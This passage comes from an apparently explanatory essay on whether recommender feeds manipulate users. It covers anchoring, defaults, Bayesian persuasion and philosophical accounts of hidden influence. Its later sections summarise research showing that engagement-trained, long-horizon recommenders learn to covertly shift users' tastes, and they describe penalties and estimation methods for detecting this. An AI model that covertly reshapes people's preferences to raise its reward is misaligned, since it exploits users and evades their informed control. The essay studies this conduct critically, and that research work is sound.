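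An audit with bots can't answer the question either. Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising recommender would have looked balanced for a while to anyone who recorded only the political leaning of its picks. A platform could run a better test by training two recommenders that differ only in their optimisation horizon, randomly assigning new users to one or the other for a year, and then offering both groups the same slate. If the users of the long-horizon system had changed more, and in ways that raised their later engagement, that would be evidence that the system had learned to change them because it was trained over a longer horizon.

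## Whether a selection can be false or give reasons

Even if a platform proved that its feed changes people, someone would still have to judge whether it does so fairly. Two of the message-based criteria are whether what a speaker says is true and whether it gives good reasons. At first, neither seems to apply to a feed.

The creators of the videos in Nora's feed are responsible for the claims in them, so if a video gives the wrong date for a murder, its creator made the mistake. The company only put the video ahead of another one. An order such as "video A, then video B" can't be true or false, so there is nothing in it to deny. If showing a video meant asserting its contents, a feed with two rival accounts of the same murder would contradict itself, and so would a library that stocked both sides of an argument. A place in a list also doesn't seem to be a reason for believing or doing anything.

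This is right about the claims made in the videos. But companies also make claims about the videos, and people draw conclusions from how companies arrange them.

### Labels and predicted ratings

Many feeds label their selections, and a label can be true or false once its meaning is settled. "Trending" means that many people are watching something now, which can be checked in the company's logs. "Recommended for you" is vaguer. In the earlier scoring example, the true-crime video ranked above the cooking video although Nora was only half as likely to like it. The label on the true-crime video is true if it means that she will probably watch to the end, but false if she takes it to mean that she will like this video more than the others.

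A predicted star rating is more precise. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how such ratings affect people's own judgements. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching. The displayed rating worked as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. When the researchers raised or lowered it, participants' own ratings moved in the same direction, roughly in proportion.

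The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, which suggests they treated the rating partly as information about the programme. To that extent, the rating gave them a reason to think well or badly of it, though a bad reason if the rating was inaccurate.

What people report may still differ from what they enjoyed. In later experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays biased people's ratings less than numbers did, although no display removed the bias (*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*). Part of the bias came from scale compatibility, which means that a displayed number influences an answer more when both use the same kind of scale. Some of the effect may therefore come from how people fill in a rating. Ratings given straight after a programme also can't show whether people would want more of it a month later.

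Anchoring also makes the company's prediction harder to check. Suppose Nora would have given a programme 3 stars, but the site predicts 4.5 and this pulls her rating up to 3.5. The prediction is wrong by 1.5 stars, but the logged error is only 1. To measure the real error, the company would have to hide its prediction from some viewers until they had rated the programme.

### Defaults as advice

A default usually has no label, but people may still take it as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, tested this in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. When participants played the policymaker, those who were willing to donate their organs and thought others should be were more likely to make donation the default. Participants who learned which default a policymaker had chosen inferred what the policymaker would do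 and thought others should do. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports that three of the experiments were successfully replicated with 602 Americans.

People also use defaults to steer each other. In *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020) asked 146 students to imagine arranging lunch with a friend and assigned each a preferred restaurant. The students then chose between two text messages, each naming one restaurant and inviting the friend to ask for the other. About 88% sent the message naming their assigned restaurant.

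A default reveals more when the person who sets it and the person who faces it want the same thing. McKenzie, Leong and Sher describe a game by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald in which one player set a default for another. The first player chose the best default 98% of the time when their interests matched, but only 56% of the time when their interests conflicted. That is close to chance, so the default then revealed almost nothing. A Netflix viewer may reasonably infer from autoplay that Netflix wants her to keep watching, but she has much less reason to infer that another episode would be good for her.

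Advice is also only one reason defaults work. *Default pull* lists others, including inattention, the effort of switching and reluctance to give up what one already seems to have. Even people who follow a default as advice need not have learned anything about the options. *Nudging to donate organs* distinguishes people who follow policymakers' apparent recommendation because they have no settled preference from people who prefer whatever policymakers recommend. Changing the default gives the second group a new preference about donating, although their beliefs about donation itself may stay the same.

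### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy argues more generally, in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), that well-designed nudges work by giving people reasons. Nudges are changes to choice architecture that steer people without removing options or changing their incentives.

Levy defines a reason as a consideration for or against an action or belief. A mental process counts as reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons according to their strength, even when it is fast and unconscious. He argues that it is rational to give some weight to recommendations, and that defaults and prominent positions often work as unspoken recommendations. Someone who accepts a good default is therefore responding to a good reason, much as if a knowledgeable friend had advised her.

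Ballot papers are a difficult case for this view. Candidates at the top gain votes, although officials usually order names alphabetically or by lot. Levy suggests that voters treat a high position as a recommendation. The process behind this is still a form of reasoning, but it goes wrong here because nobody has recommended anyone.

He accepts that choice architecture can also undermine people's autonomy, and says that a bad default does this by giving them a bad reason. On this view, the criterion of good reasons applies to the order of a feed as well as its words. A video's position at the top gives Nora a reason to watch it, and that reason is bad if the ranking is based on something other than her interests.

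One objection is that many nudges give people no relevant information. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* points out that placing food at eye level doesn't tell people whether it is healthy. Levy could answer that the food's position hints at what the canteen recommends. But a customer who takes a salad because it is the first thing she sees may never have thought about the canteen's recommendations.

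Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025), in *Nudging for judging that p*, accept that quick, unreflective processes can respond to reasons, but doubt that people respond to nudges in proportion to the reasons given. Weak reasons are easy to find. A well-loved actor reading the lines in a campaign advert is slight evidence that the lines are true, but the campaign hired him for his voice and the roles people remember him in. Piedrahita and Vermaire argue that if defaults worked only as advice, they should be no more effective than open advice. Yet making organ donation the default has raised enrolment more than official appeals have.

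Both sides could cite an experiment with lung specialists that Levy discusses. When the specialists read about a patient and decided whether to order a scan, 54% ordered it. When they read that someone had ordered the scan but it had not yet been done, 71% let the order stand. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

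The difference of 17 percentage points could reflect respect for a colleague's judgement, reluctance to undo a decision, or both. A third group of doctors could help separate these explanations. Suppose they read that a colleague had recommended the scan but had not ordered it, and 60% then ordered it. The recommendation would account for about 6 of the 17 points, and the other 11 would need another explanation. Without such a comparison, the result shows that an existing order affects doctors, but not whether the size of the effect is justified.

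### True items that mislead together

A feed can also mislead people through its mix of videos, even if every video is accurate. Suppose violent burglaries make up 2% of crimes in Nora's city but 20% of the crimes in her feed. If she treats the feed as a fair sample, she will overestimate violent burglary's share of the city's crime by a factor of ten.

She could correct for this if she knew the selection rule. The city has 2 violent burglaries for every 98 other crimes, while her feed has 20 for every 80. The system is therefore more likely to pick a violent burglary than another crime by a factor of

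k = (20/80) ÷ (2/98) = 12.25

To recover the true figure, she divides the odds in her feed by k. This gives 0.25 ÷ 12.25, or about 0.0204, which is the same as 2 to 98. The correction is only as good as her estimate of k:

| Nora's estimate of k | Share of crime she infers |
|---|---|
| 1 (a fair sample) | 20% |
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 12.25 (the true value) | 2% |
| 20 | 1.2% |

Personalisation makes k hard to estimate because k then depends on Nora's viewing history and changes as she watches. Under some rules, she could learn nothing from the share in the feed. If the system always gave violent burglaries a fifth of its crime slots to keep her watching, she would see 20% whether they had doubled or halved, so she should keep her earlier estimate.

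People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Piedrahita and Vermaire defend this as a reasonable use of evidence because, all else being equal, people usually come across common things more often. But all else is not equal in a feed, and Nora can easily recall violent burglaries partly because the system kept choosing them.

Whether anyone has told Nora something false depends on how the company presents the collection. A channel called "Crime in your city this week" implies that its mix is roughly representative, but a feed called "For you" doesn't. Either could give Nora the same false belief about the share of burglaries that are violent. Researchers could test viewers' beliefs by asking them to estimate that share and comparing their answers with police records. That test wouldn't distinguish the channel from the feed, but a test of the company's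 claims would.

### Selection as a signal

Someone who knew the selection rule and did this arithmetic would not be misled on average, but the person who chose the rule could still steer her. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the judge knows the method and the prosecutor must report the result honestly.

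Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30 of every 100 defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them.

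The judge is not misled about how many defendants are guilty. Across all the cases, her estimates of the probability of guilt average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the figure she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can produce any distribution of beliefs in a rational receiver, as long as those beliefs average to the receiver's starting belief.

Suppose a platform has 100 series and Nora would enjoy 30 of them. She knows how many but not which ones, and she watches any series that she has at least an even chance of enjoying. If the platform promotes those 30 and another 30 that she won't enjoy, and she knows that it does this, she will watch all 60. A promoted series has a 50% chance of suiting her, compared with 30% for a series picked at random, so promotion gives her a genuine reason to watch.

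But she may be no better off. Without promotion she would skip every series and be right about 70 of them. With it, she is right to watch 30 and to skip 40, again 70 in total. If each right choice counts equally, as it does for the judge, only the platform gains. A selection can therefore involve no falsehood and give a real reason, yet benefit only the party that designed it.

These examples assume that the sender follows a known rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies receivers who can't tell whether the sender has influenced a report. Suppose Nora suspects that each series has a 10% chance of promotion regardless of the rule. A promoted series would have only about a 47% chance of suiting her, so she would stop following the promotions. The platform would have to be more selective for her to follow them again. If she never suspected anything, the platform could exploit her trust.

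The theory covers only part of what a feed may do. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and distinguishes it from using incentives to change people's preferences over actions. In the model, Nora would enjoy the same 30 series before and after the platform promoted them. The model can explain how a selection changes what she chooses, but not how it might change what she enjoys.

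### When a selection is a claim

A selection should not count as a claim merely because people can learn something from it, as they can from defaults, positions and samples. If it did, anyone who arranged anything would be making claims, because some item always has to come first. An alphabetical ballot would amount to an endorsement of the candidate at the top. Leaving out a default wouldn't help, since participants in the replication drew conclusions about policymakers who had not set one. If every arrangement made a claim, accusing a company of making a false one would no longer distinguish it from companies that had merely put things in some order.

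People can infer things that nobody has claimed, as when someone sees a wet pavement and concludes that it has rained. It seems reasonable to call a selection a claim only if it conveys something specific enough to be false and the person or company responsible invites others to rely on it. A displayed prediction of 4.5 stars meets both conditions. A pension plan that an employer selects as the default and presents as suitable for its staff roughly meets them too.

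A top position in an unlabelled feed is much less clear. It could mean that Nora will enjoy the video, that she will finish it, or that similar users finished it. Levy describes setting a default as communicative because people recognise the intention behind it, but nobody at the company chose this video for Nora, and the company may not have intended to recommend it. The company did choose the scoring rule, so it is easier to hold it responsible for what it says about the rule than for an unspoken claim about each video.

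### When there is no belief to correct

Truth and good reasons are useful tests when a selection works by changing beliefs, but they are harder to apply when exposure changes a taste directly, as it seemed to do for the people who came to like octagons they couldn't recognise.

One could try to extend Levy's view to such cases. In an earlier paper, *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he proposes that a process is part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably helps people deliberate better. Liking familiar things might pass this test, since something a person has encountered many times without harm is probably safe. Nora's forty true-crime videos would then have given her a reason to like the genre, but a very weak one, because the fortieth video mostly shows that the system chose true crime again. If her liking grew much more than that reason justified, Piedrahita and Vermaire's objection would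 apply too.

Explaining the selection to Nora would help show what had changed. If she watches true crime to protect herself, she should lose some interest on learning that violent burglary's share of her feed is ten times its share of the city's crime. If exposure has changed her taste, or she opens the app out of habit, learning this may make no difference. The test is imperfect, because false beliefs can survive a correction and a taste can outlast the belief that produced it.

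A stricter version of the reasons criterion would rule out any influence that changes a taste without giving a reason for it, which would include far more than feeds. For example, Nora may have come to love cooking through evenings in her grandmother's kitchen, where nobody gave her an argument for it either.

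## Hidden influence, bypassed reasoning and intent as tests of curation

Nora's grandmother never argued for cooking, but Nora could see that her grandmother hoped to pass it on, and Nora could always have gone outside to play. Several philosophers judge influence by features like these, which concern how it works much more than what anyone says. Their tests look more promising for feeds, since a company can steer someone secretly or bypass her judgement without making any claim.

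Three feeds make useful test cases: a chronological feed, an engagement-trained feed like the one that led Nora to true crime, and a feed that she has asked to build her interest in mathematics. The mathematics feed starts with football statistics and moves gradually towards probability. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention a similar request and suggest that a person can meaningfully consent to such influence.

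### Influence that someone hides

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The influence may act on her beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour. It is hidden if she isn't aware of it, or if it defeats the assumptions she would normally rely on to notice it. The manipulator must also intend it to stay hidden. Manipulators usually exploit some weakness in how people decide, and targeting one person's particular weaknesses makes the manipulation worse, but neither is strictly necessary.

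They give the example of someone who loves martinis but agrees that she shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, she knows what they are doing and can weigh it up, so they haven't manipulated her even if she gives in. Suppose other friends know she worries about her weight and secretly plan to share articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. If she then decides not to drink, they have manipulated her, even though she made the choice she already thought best. They only selected articles, which may all have been accurate, so the test can apply to pure curation.

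The chronological feed passes because Nora can state its rule herself. The mathematics feed also passes, as long as its only aim is the one she gave it. It would fail if a tutoring company had secretly paid to have its videos put first.

The engagement-trained feed is harder to judge. Nora knows that it is personalised and that the company wants her to keep watching, but she doesn't know how it ranks videos or that her tastes may shift. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say how much a person must know before an influence stops being hidden. Susser and colleagues think a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs need not explain the psychology behind them, because smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there and how they work. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to require the warnings, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the influence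 would be hidden.

By this standard, Nora doesn't need to know the ranking formula, but her reasonable assumptions about the feed should be true. She might assume that it follows her tastes. If the company had found that moving users towards true crime kept them watching longer, and had hidden it, the company would be exploiting her false assumption. If nobody at the company had noticed the effect, nobody could have intended to hide it, so the feed would meet the standard.

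Some designs that people never asked for also pass the test. Susser and colleagues discuss how Uber lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, which leaves less time to decide whether to stop. Drivers understand what is happening, so the practice is not obviously manipulative. By the same reasoning, Netflix's autoplay would pass too, even though it lengthens viewing.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can happen in plain view. He describes a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotionally stirring posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes to resent the media and the left. Susser and colleagues would say that the person in such a case was either unable to resist, and so coerced, or moved by bad reasons. Klenk replies that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being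 manipulation as soon as the victim found out. He thinks this requirement would put the burden on victims to be alert and encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

How much awareness protects people is partly an empirical question. Mondragón Briseño (2024), in *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems*, simulated a book recommender that favoured certain books. The simulated readers' preferences shifted by 9.79% when they didn't know this and by 4.01% when they did, compared with 2.58% under a recommender that favoured none. Awareness therefore removed about 80% of the extra shift. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how readers respond to such knowledge, and real readers may respond differently.

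### Influence that bypasses deliberation

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch proposed a test in 2010 that doesn't depend on secrecy. They describe autonomy as the extent to which people control their own evaluations and deliberation, and say a nudge reduces it by pushing people towards a choice through something other than rational persuasion (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). In their view, attempts to undermine this control are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion (quoted in Gingerich 2015).

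Hausman and Welch compare a seat-belt law with a hypothetical television message, flashed too briefly to notice, that makes people brush their teeth. The law limits a driver's options, but she still chooses to put on the belt. The message takes away some of the viewer's control over her choice, though it leaves every option open. It may therefore threaten liberty more than the law does, even though brushing is good for her.

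Levy would deny that most nudges bypass reasoning at all, but mere exposure and habit seem to bypass it at least sometimes. To that extent, the engagement-trained feed fails this test, but the chronological feed can fail it in the same way. If Nora's friends happened to post forty true-crime clips in a month, the repetition could influence her just as much.

The mathematics feed fails the test most clearly if each video is judged separately, because its whole purpose is to build an interest through familiarity. But Nora deliberated before she asked for it, much as someone might decide to keep biscuits on a high shelf. It makes more sense to ask whether she controls the process as a whole. She does control the mathematics feed, provided she can stop it, but she never made a similar decision about true crime.

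Even this version would rule out much of the influence in ordinary life. People pick up tastes from the street they grow up on and the music their friends play, without deciding to. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, warn against picturing the self as sealed off from outside influence, since cognitive science research shows that decisions depend heavily on context. They also note that when a theory treats some causes of behaviour as threats to autonomy, it is hard to separate those causes from ordinary ones without being arbitrary.

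Hausman and Welch use intention as the test. They argue that someone who deliberately shapes a person's choices imposes their will on her, even if her choices would have been just as distorted without any design. A street has no will to impose, and whether a trained system has one, or passes on someone else's, is a separate problem.

### Faulty states and careless methods

In a 1996 paper summarised by Susser and colleagues, Robert Noggle tests for manipulation by looking at the states of mind an influence produces. Ideally, beliefs are true, people desire what they have reason to want, and emotions suit the situation. A manipulator moves one of these away from its ideal, for example by lying, tempting or provoking. Noggle's later work adds attention, which goes wrong when something stands out more than its importance warrants.

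By this test, Nora's burglary-heavy feed can distort her attention as well as her beliefs. Her new desire is harder to assess, because someone has to judge whether she has good reason to want true crime. Similarly, the mathematics feed passes only if mathematics is worth wanting. The test is therefore less neutral about how to live than message-based criteria, which were attractive because of their neutrality.

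Noggle and the philosopher Anne Barnhill also disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle uses the manipulator's own, so a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of standards the manipulator accepts. Barnhill uses ideals that are objectively in the target's interest. A ranking model has no ideals about what Nora should want, so Noggle's version needs a person, such as an engineer who promotes a genre he thinks is worthless. Barnhill's version can apply without such a person, and could even count against a chronological feed, since people who switched to one in the Meta trials saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

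Klenk's own test concerns the influencer's attitude to the method. On his account, an influencer acts manipulatively towards a person if and only if:

- the influencer aims for her to do, think or feel something by means of some method
- the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Suppose the company aims to get Nora to watch another video. If it ranks videos by how long she will watch, and doesn't care whether the ranking helps her see why any video is worth her time, it meets both conditions, even though she knows what it is doing. Autoplay can also fail this test when it is done openly.

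The chronological feed could pass or fail depending on why the company chose it. If the company wanted to help Nora keep up with people she had decided to follow, it cared about her reasons. If it chose the feed only because tests showed that users checked a chronological feed more often, it was careless. An outsider couldn't tell which motive the company had by looking at the feed, though the company's records might show it.

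A mathematics feed would fail Klenk's test if it relied on cliffhangers and daily streaks with no concern for showing Nora what is interesting about mathematics. But his definition doesn't imply that this is wrong. He suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as when parents steer young children who can't yet grasp the reasons, and Nora's request might justify it here.

Klenk's first condition also leaves a gap. The company aims to keep Nora watching, but it may not aim to make her love true crime. If it doesn't, his test covers how the company keeps her watching but doesn't cover the resulting change in her tastes.

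### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues break manipulation by AI systems into four parts, without claiming that this is a final definition. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. It has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. They cite a definition of *harm* on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it.

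| | Chronological feed | Engagement-trained feed | Requested mathematics feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | None in the sorting rule | Present if changing Nora's tastes raises later engagement | Present by design |
| Intent | None in the sorting rule | Depends on what its choices respond to | Present if it plans how to build her interest |
| Covertness | Low | High about the method and its effect on her tastes | Low about the aim, higher about the method |
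| Harm | Possible, through unreliable posts | Possible, through lost sleep | Possible, through neglect of other interests |

Counting the entries in the table doesn't give a verdict. Judged only by incentive and intent, the mathematics feed looks worst. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, but Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a system that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn, even though the system would be useless if it didn't try to change the pupils. An incentive also isn't strictly necessary for manipulation, since an untrained system choosing at random could, very rarely, do everything a manipulator would.

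They consider covertness a likely requirement. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if she knows but doesn't agree. This works for the mathematics feed, although "persuasion" is an odd word for a change that needs no argument. It works less well for Klenk's Twitter user, who knows what is happening and doesn't welcome it. She would count as coerced even though she could close the app.

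Covertness is also hard to measure. Nora may not know how the system decides, how the company trained it, or even that a system is operating, and it is unclear which of these makes the influence covert. Asking users whether a feed has changed them may prompt some to say yes. Harm is hard to judge because it depends on what would otherwise have happened to Nora.

### Intent in a trained system

Training may have produced Nora's move to true crime without anyone at the company planning it. The question then is whether the system intended the move in any useful sense. Carroll and colleagues stress that talking about a system's intent does not imply that it has a mind or make its designers less responsible. They want to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful recommendation that a system makes only once while trying things at random.

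Henry Ashton modelled one definition of intent on criminal law. It requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. A myopic ranker that shows Nora true crime has alternatives, and it may benefit later if her tastes change. But it predicts only her response to the next video, so it doesn't foresee the change. A recommender with a long horizon comes closer to meeting the definition, because it estimates how today's choice affects later clicks. It may still represent only those clicks, without any representation of the tastes that produce them.

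Another approach is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its policy changes. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with users whose tastes stay fixed would apply this idea to Nora's feed. If a system retrained on such users recommends much less true crime, the original system's effect on tastes helped produce its policy.

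This would be better evidence than anything in the system's code, but it leaves open what has the intent. Once trained, a system may keep the same policy whatever happens to its users. In that case the training adapts rather than the system, and people decide what to reward and which version to keep.

Susser and colleagues' test hardly applies to these people if they never meant to hide anything. Other accounts don't require an intent to hide. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to pursue an aim while being reckless about how she achieves it. A company that trains for engagement and never checks how this affects users' tastes might qualify under Baron's account, and also under Klenk's carelessness test.

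Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, and they take this as some evidence that recommenders can learn to exploit users' reactions. Other causes, such as what people choose to post, probably contribute to the problem too. But a company that has corrected one such pattern has reason to look for others, so ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse.

### Unavoidable arrangements and continuous adjustment

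Defenders of nudging often point out that somebody has to arrange the options. A canteen must put some dish first, and a feed must put some video at the top. Hausman and Welch partly agree, saying that shaping a choice must be permissible when it is unavoidable. They also approve of measures such as cooling-off periods, which counteract errors without pushing people towards any option. A pause between videos could work the same way.

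The argument shows only that the company must use some arrangement. It doesn't justify choosing the arrangement that keeps Nora up latest when the company could have sorted by date or let her choose. Hausman and Welch separately ask whether a design distorts people's decisions more than they would have been distorted anyway. An engagement-trained feed could distort Nora's decisions more, even though every alternative would also have influenced her.

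A company might answer that it chooses the arrangement users would want if they thought clearly. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects to this standard because behavioural economics suggests that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. If Nora's ranking is unsettled and the feed helps to settle it, the company can't simply use that ranking to decide what to show her.

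The legal scholar Karen Yeung's idea of the hypernudge challenges the comparison with a canteen more directly. As Susser and colleagues explain it, a hypernudge is a choice environment that uses data to keep adjusting to each person. The canteen's layout is fixed and the same for everyone, whereas a feed changes as Nora reacts. The feed also draws on patterns across the whole population, which may reveal weaknesses she doesn't know she has.

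Personalisation can make a nudge more effective even when the content stays the same. Suppose that putting a burglary video first keeps 30% of one half of users and 10% of the other half up past midnight, while putting a fraud video first does the reverse. Putting the same video first for everybody keeps 20% of users up, while showing each user the more effective video first keeps 30% up.

Adjustment also makes a nudge harder to resist. Someone who passes the same salads every day can learn to ignore them, and can discuss the layout with other customers. If Nora learns to ignore one kind of video, the system shows her another, and her friends see different feeds. But a good teacher also adjusts continually to each pupil, and the mathematics feed would be less useful to Nora if it didn't adjust to her. Hypernudging gives a company more influence, but whether the company wrongs Nora still depends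 on what it uses that influence for.

### Power over many people at once

Influence on this scale can be objectionable even if no individual has a strong complaint. Critics of government nudging make this argument, as Schmidt explains in *The Power to Nudge*. They argue that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or mandates and so harder for individuals and voters to control, which gives a government that can nudge widely more uncontrolled power over its citizens. Schmidt thinks that transparency and democratic control can answer the objection, but users have no comparable democratic control over a private feed.

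Claire Benn and Seth Lazar extend the concern to companies in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022). They argue that objections about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are stronger against the whole system of automated influence than against single interactions between a company and a user. They see a deeper problem of legitimacy, which concerns who may hold such power and how they may use it.

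Suppose a change in ranking shifts the political priorities of one user in 200. On a platform with 40 million users, that is 200,000 people. None of them could show that the ranking was responsible, and a test for individual manipulation might not identify anyone. The company could still predict the total and choose the ranking because of it. Susser and colleagues think that influence over political decisions calls for a stronger response than influence over purchases, because self-government depends on citizens making up their own minds.

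Consent doesn't remove this kind of power. Nora chose mathematics, but the company still chooses which teachers and examples she sees. If ten million people made the same request, one company's ranking would strongly influence how the subject is taught, and none of them would have agreed to that.

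## Judging a preference change against a baseline

Tests for hidden influence, bypassed reasoning and intent depend on how a change came about, which outsiders often can't see. Another approach is to compare the change with a baseline, the course the person's preferences would have taken without the system. If Nora would have come to love true crime just as much without the feed, the feed made no difference to that taste. Otherwise, the gap between her actual tastes and the baseline shows how much the feed changed them. This comparison works even when there is no message and nobody meant to change her.

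Nora lived through only one winter, so nobody can observe how her preferences would otherwise have developed. Someone has to estimate that baseline and decide which departures from it matter.

### Estimating what a new feed would do

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that companies estimate how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. A company starts with its logs, which record the slates of items it has shown and what people picked. It uses these logs to train a model that takes one person's history and gives probabilities for her preferences at the next step.

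The logs don't contain preferences, so the company has to assume a rule that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that people usually pick what they value most but sometimes pick something else. If all the items are equally common in the slate, the probability of picking item x is proportional to

e^(β x · u)

Here x · u is the item's value to Nora, as before, and β sets how consistently she chooses. In September, her preferences were 0.7 for cooking and 0.2 for true crime. Offered one video of each kind, she would pick cooking 62% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 4. Training adjusts the model until its estimated preferences, combined with this rule, give high probabilities to the choices people made.

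The company can then simulate a new recommender. The model estimates Nora's current preferences from her history, the new recommender offers a slate, and the rule generates a choice. The simulation adds the slate and choice to her history, then repeats the process. Running the simulation many times shows how her preferences would probably change. The method is least reliable when the new recommender produces histories unlike any in the logs, so it works best for a company that has already tried many different policies.

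### Distance from a safe course

The company still has to judge the predicted change. Carroll and colleagues list a few kinds of change, which they call safe shifts, that they trust not to be especially harmful. They treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate, which lets them avoid defining a good change.

The simplest safe shift is no change from a person's initial preferences. But people's tastes change without any recommender, and a system that tried to freeze them would also be undesirable. Carroll and colleagues therefore add natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the changes a person would go through if she knew about all the available content, could take it all in, and had full control over how her preferences developed. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they instead use the changes a person would go through with a recommender that shows random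 slates.

The distance between the predicted course and a safe one is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

where xₜ is the item she picks at step t under the new recommender, uₜ is her preferences at that step, and vₜ is what her preferences would have been on the safe course. E stands for the average over possible outcomes. The formula gives the extra value she gets from her picks because her preferences left the safe course.

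Between September and March, Nora's preference for cooking fell from 0.7 to 0.4, and her preference for true crime rose from 0.2 to 0.6. If the safe course is for her to keep her September preferences, each true-crime video she watches in March adds 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the distance. Each cooking video adds 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, because she would have enjoyed it more in September. Three true-crime videos and four cooking videos therefore give a total distance of zero, although her tastes have changed a great deal. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace this one, and a company worried about such cases could compare the preferences directly.

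### Training with a penalty

A company can also use these distances in training. The penalised recommender maximises

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ + ν₁(xₜ · u₀) + ν₂(xₜ · nₜ)]

where u₀ is the user's initial preferences, nₜ is her preferences under random slates, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. This looks like a sum of rewards, but it comes from subtracting penalties. Write A for the total value of her picks under her actual preferences, I for their value under her initial ones, and N for their value under the random-slate ones. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement gives

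A − ⅓(A − I) − ⅓(A − N) = ⅓(A + I + N)

so the recommender does best by maximising the plain sum of the three. That is the case with both weights set to 1, which Carroll and colleagues used.

The test of the method used simulated users who follow the theory of chosen preferences by Bernheim and colleagues. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, and all users start near the same point. Users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others, so a recommender can gain by moving them to the more consistent parts. The logs contained 10,000 histories of ten steps each. A model trained on three-quarters of the histories estimated preferences in the rest almost as well as an exact calculation using the simulation's true rules.

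The table shows results for recommenders trained and scored with those true rules, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Engagement (actual preferences) | Same picks, initial preferences | Same picks, random-slate preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
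| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users would have got almost no value from the same items if they had kept their initial preferences. The combined score ranks it below the myopic recommender, which shifted preferences less. Neither recommender was trained on that score, so this is some evidence that the score can identify the more worrying system.

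Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. A large rise was likely, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that score. The fall in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, is more informative, and a company competing for users' time might not accept it.

A real company would have to train and score its recommenders with a learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon recommenders that way, the true combined scores were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it gave the unpenalised recommender 7.17, more than twice its true score. A company that approved any system above a fixed score could therefore release one whose true score was below that threshold.

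The paper acknowledges that its simulation leaves out a lot. Real preferences also change through beliefs about the world, and learning those patterns might take much more, and more varied, data. The researchers chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, which not every real recommender will do. The modeled preferences explain a person's next choice but may not capture what she wants over the long term. The rule linking preferences to choices may also be wrong. A badly wrong rule should predict people's choices poorly, but with real users nobody could check the estimated preferences against the true ones.

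### Removing the reason to change someone

Penalties discourage a recommender from moving people's preferences away from a safe course, whatever the reason for the move. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes training a system so that it gains nothing by changing those preferences.

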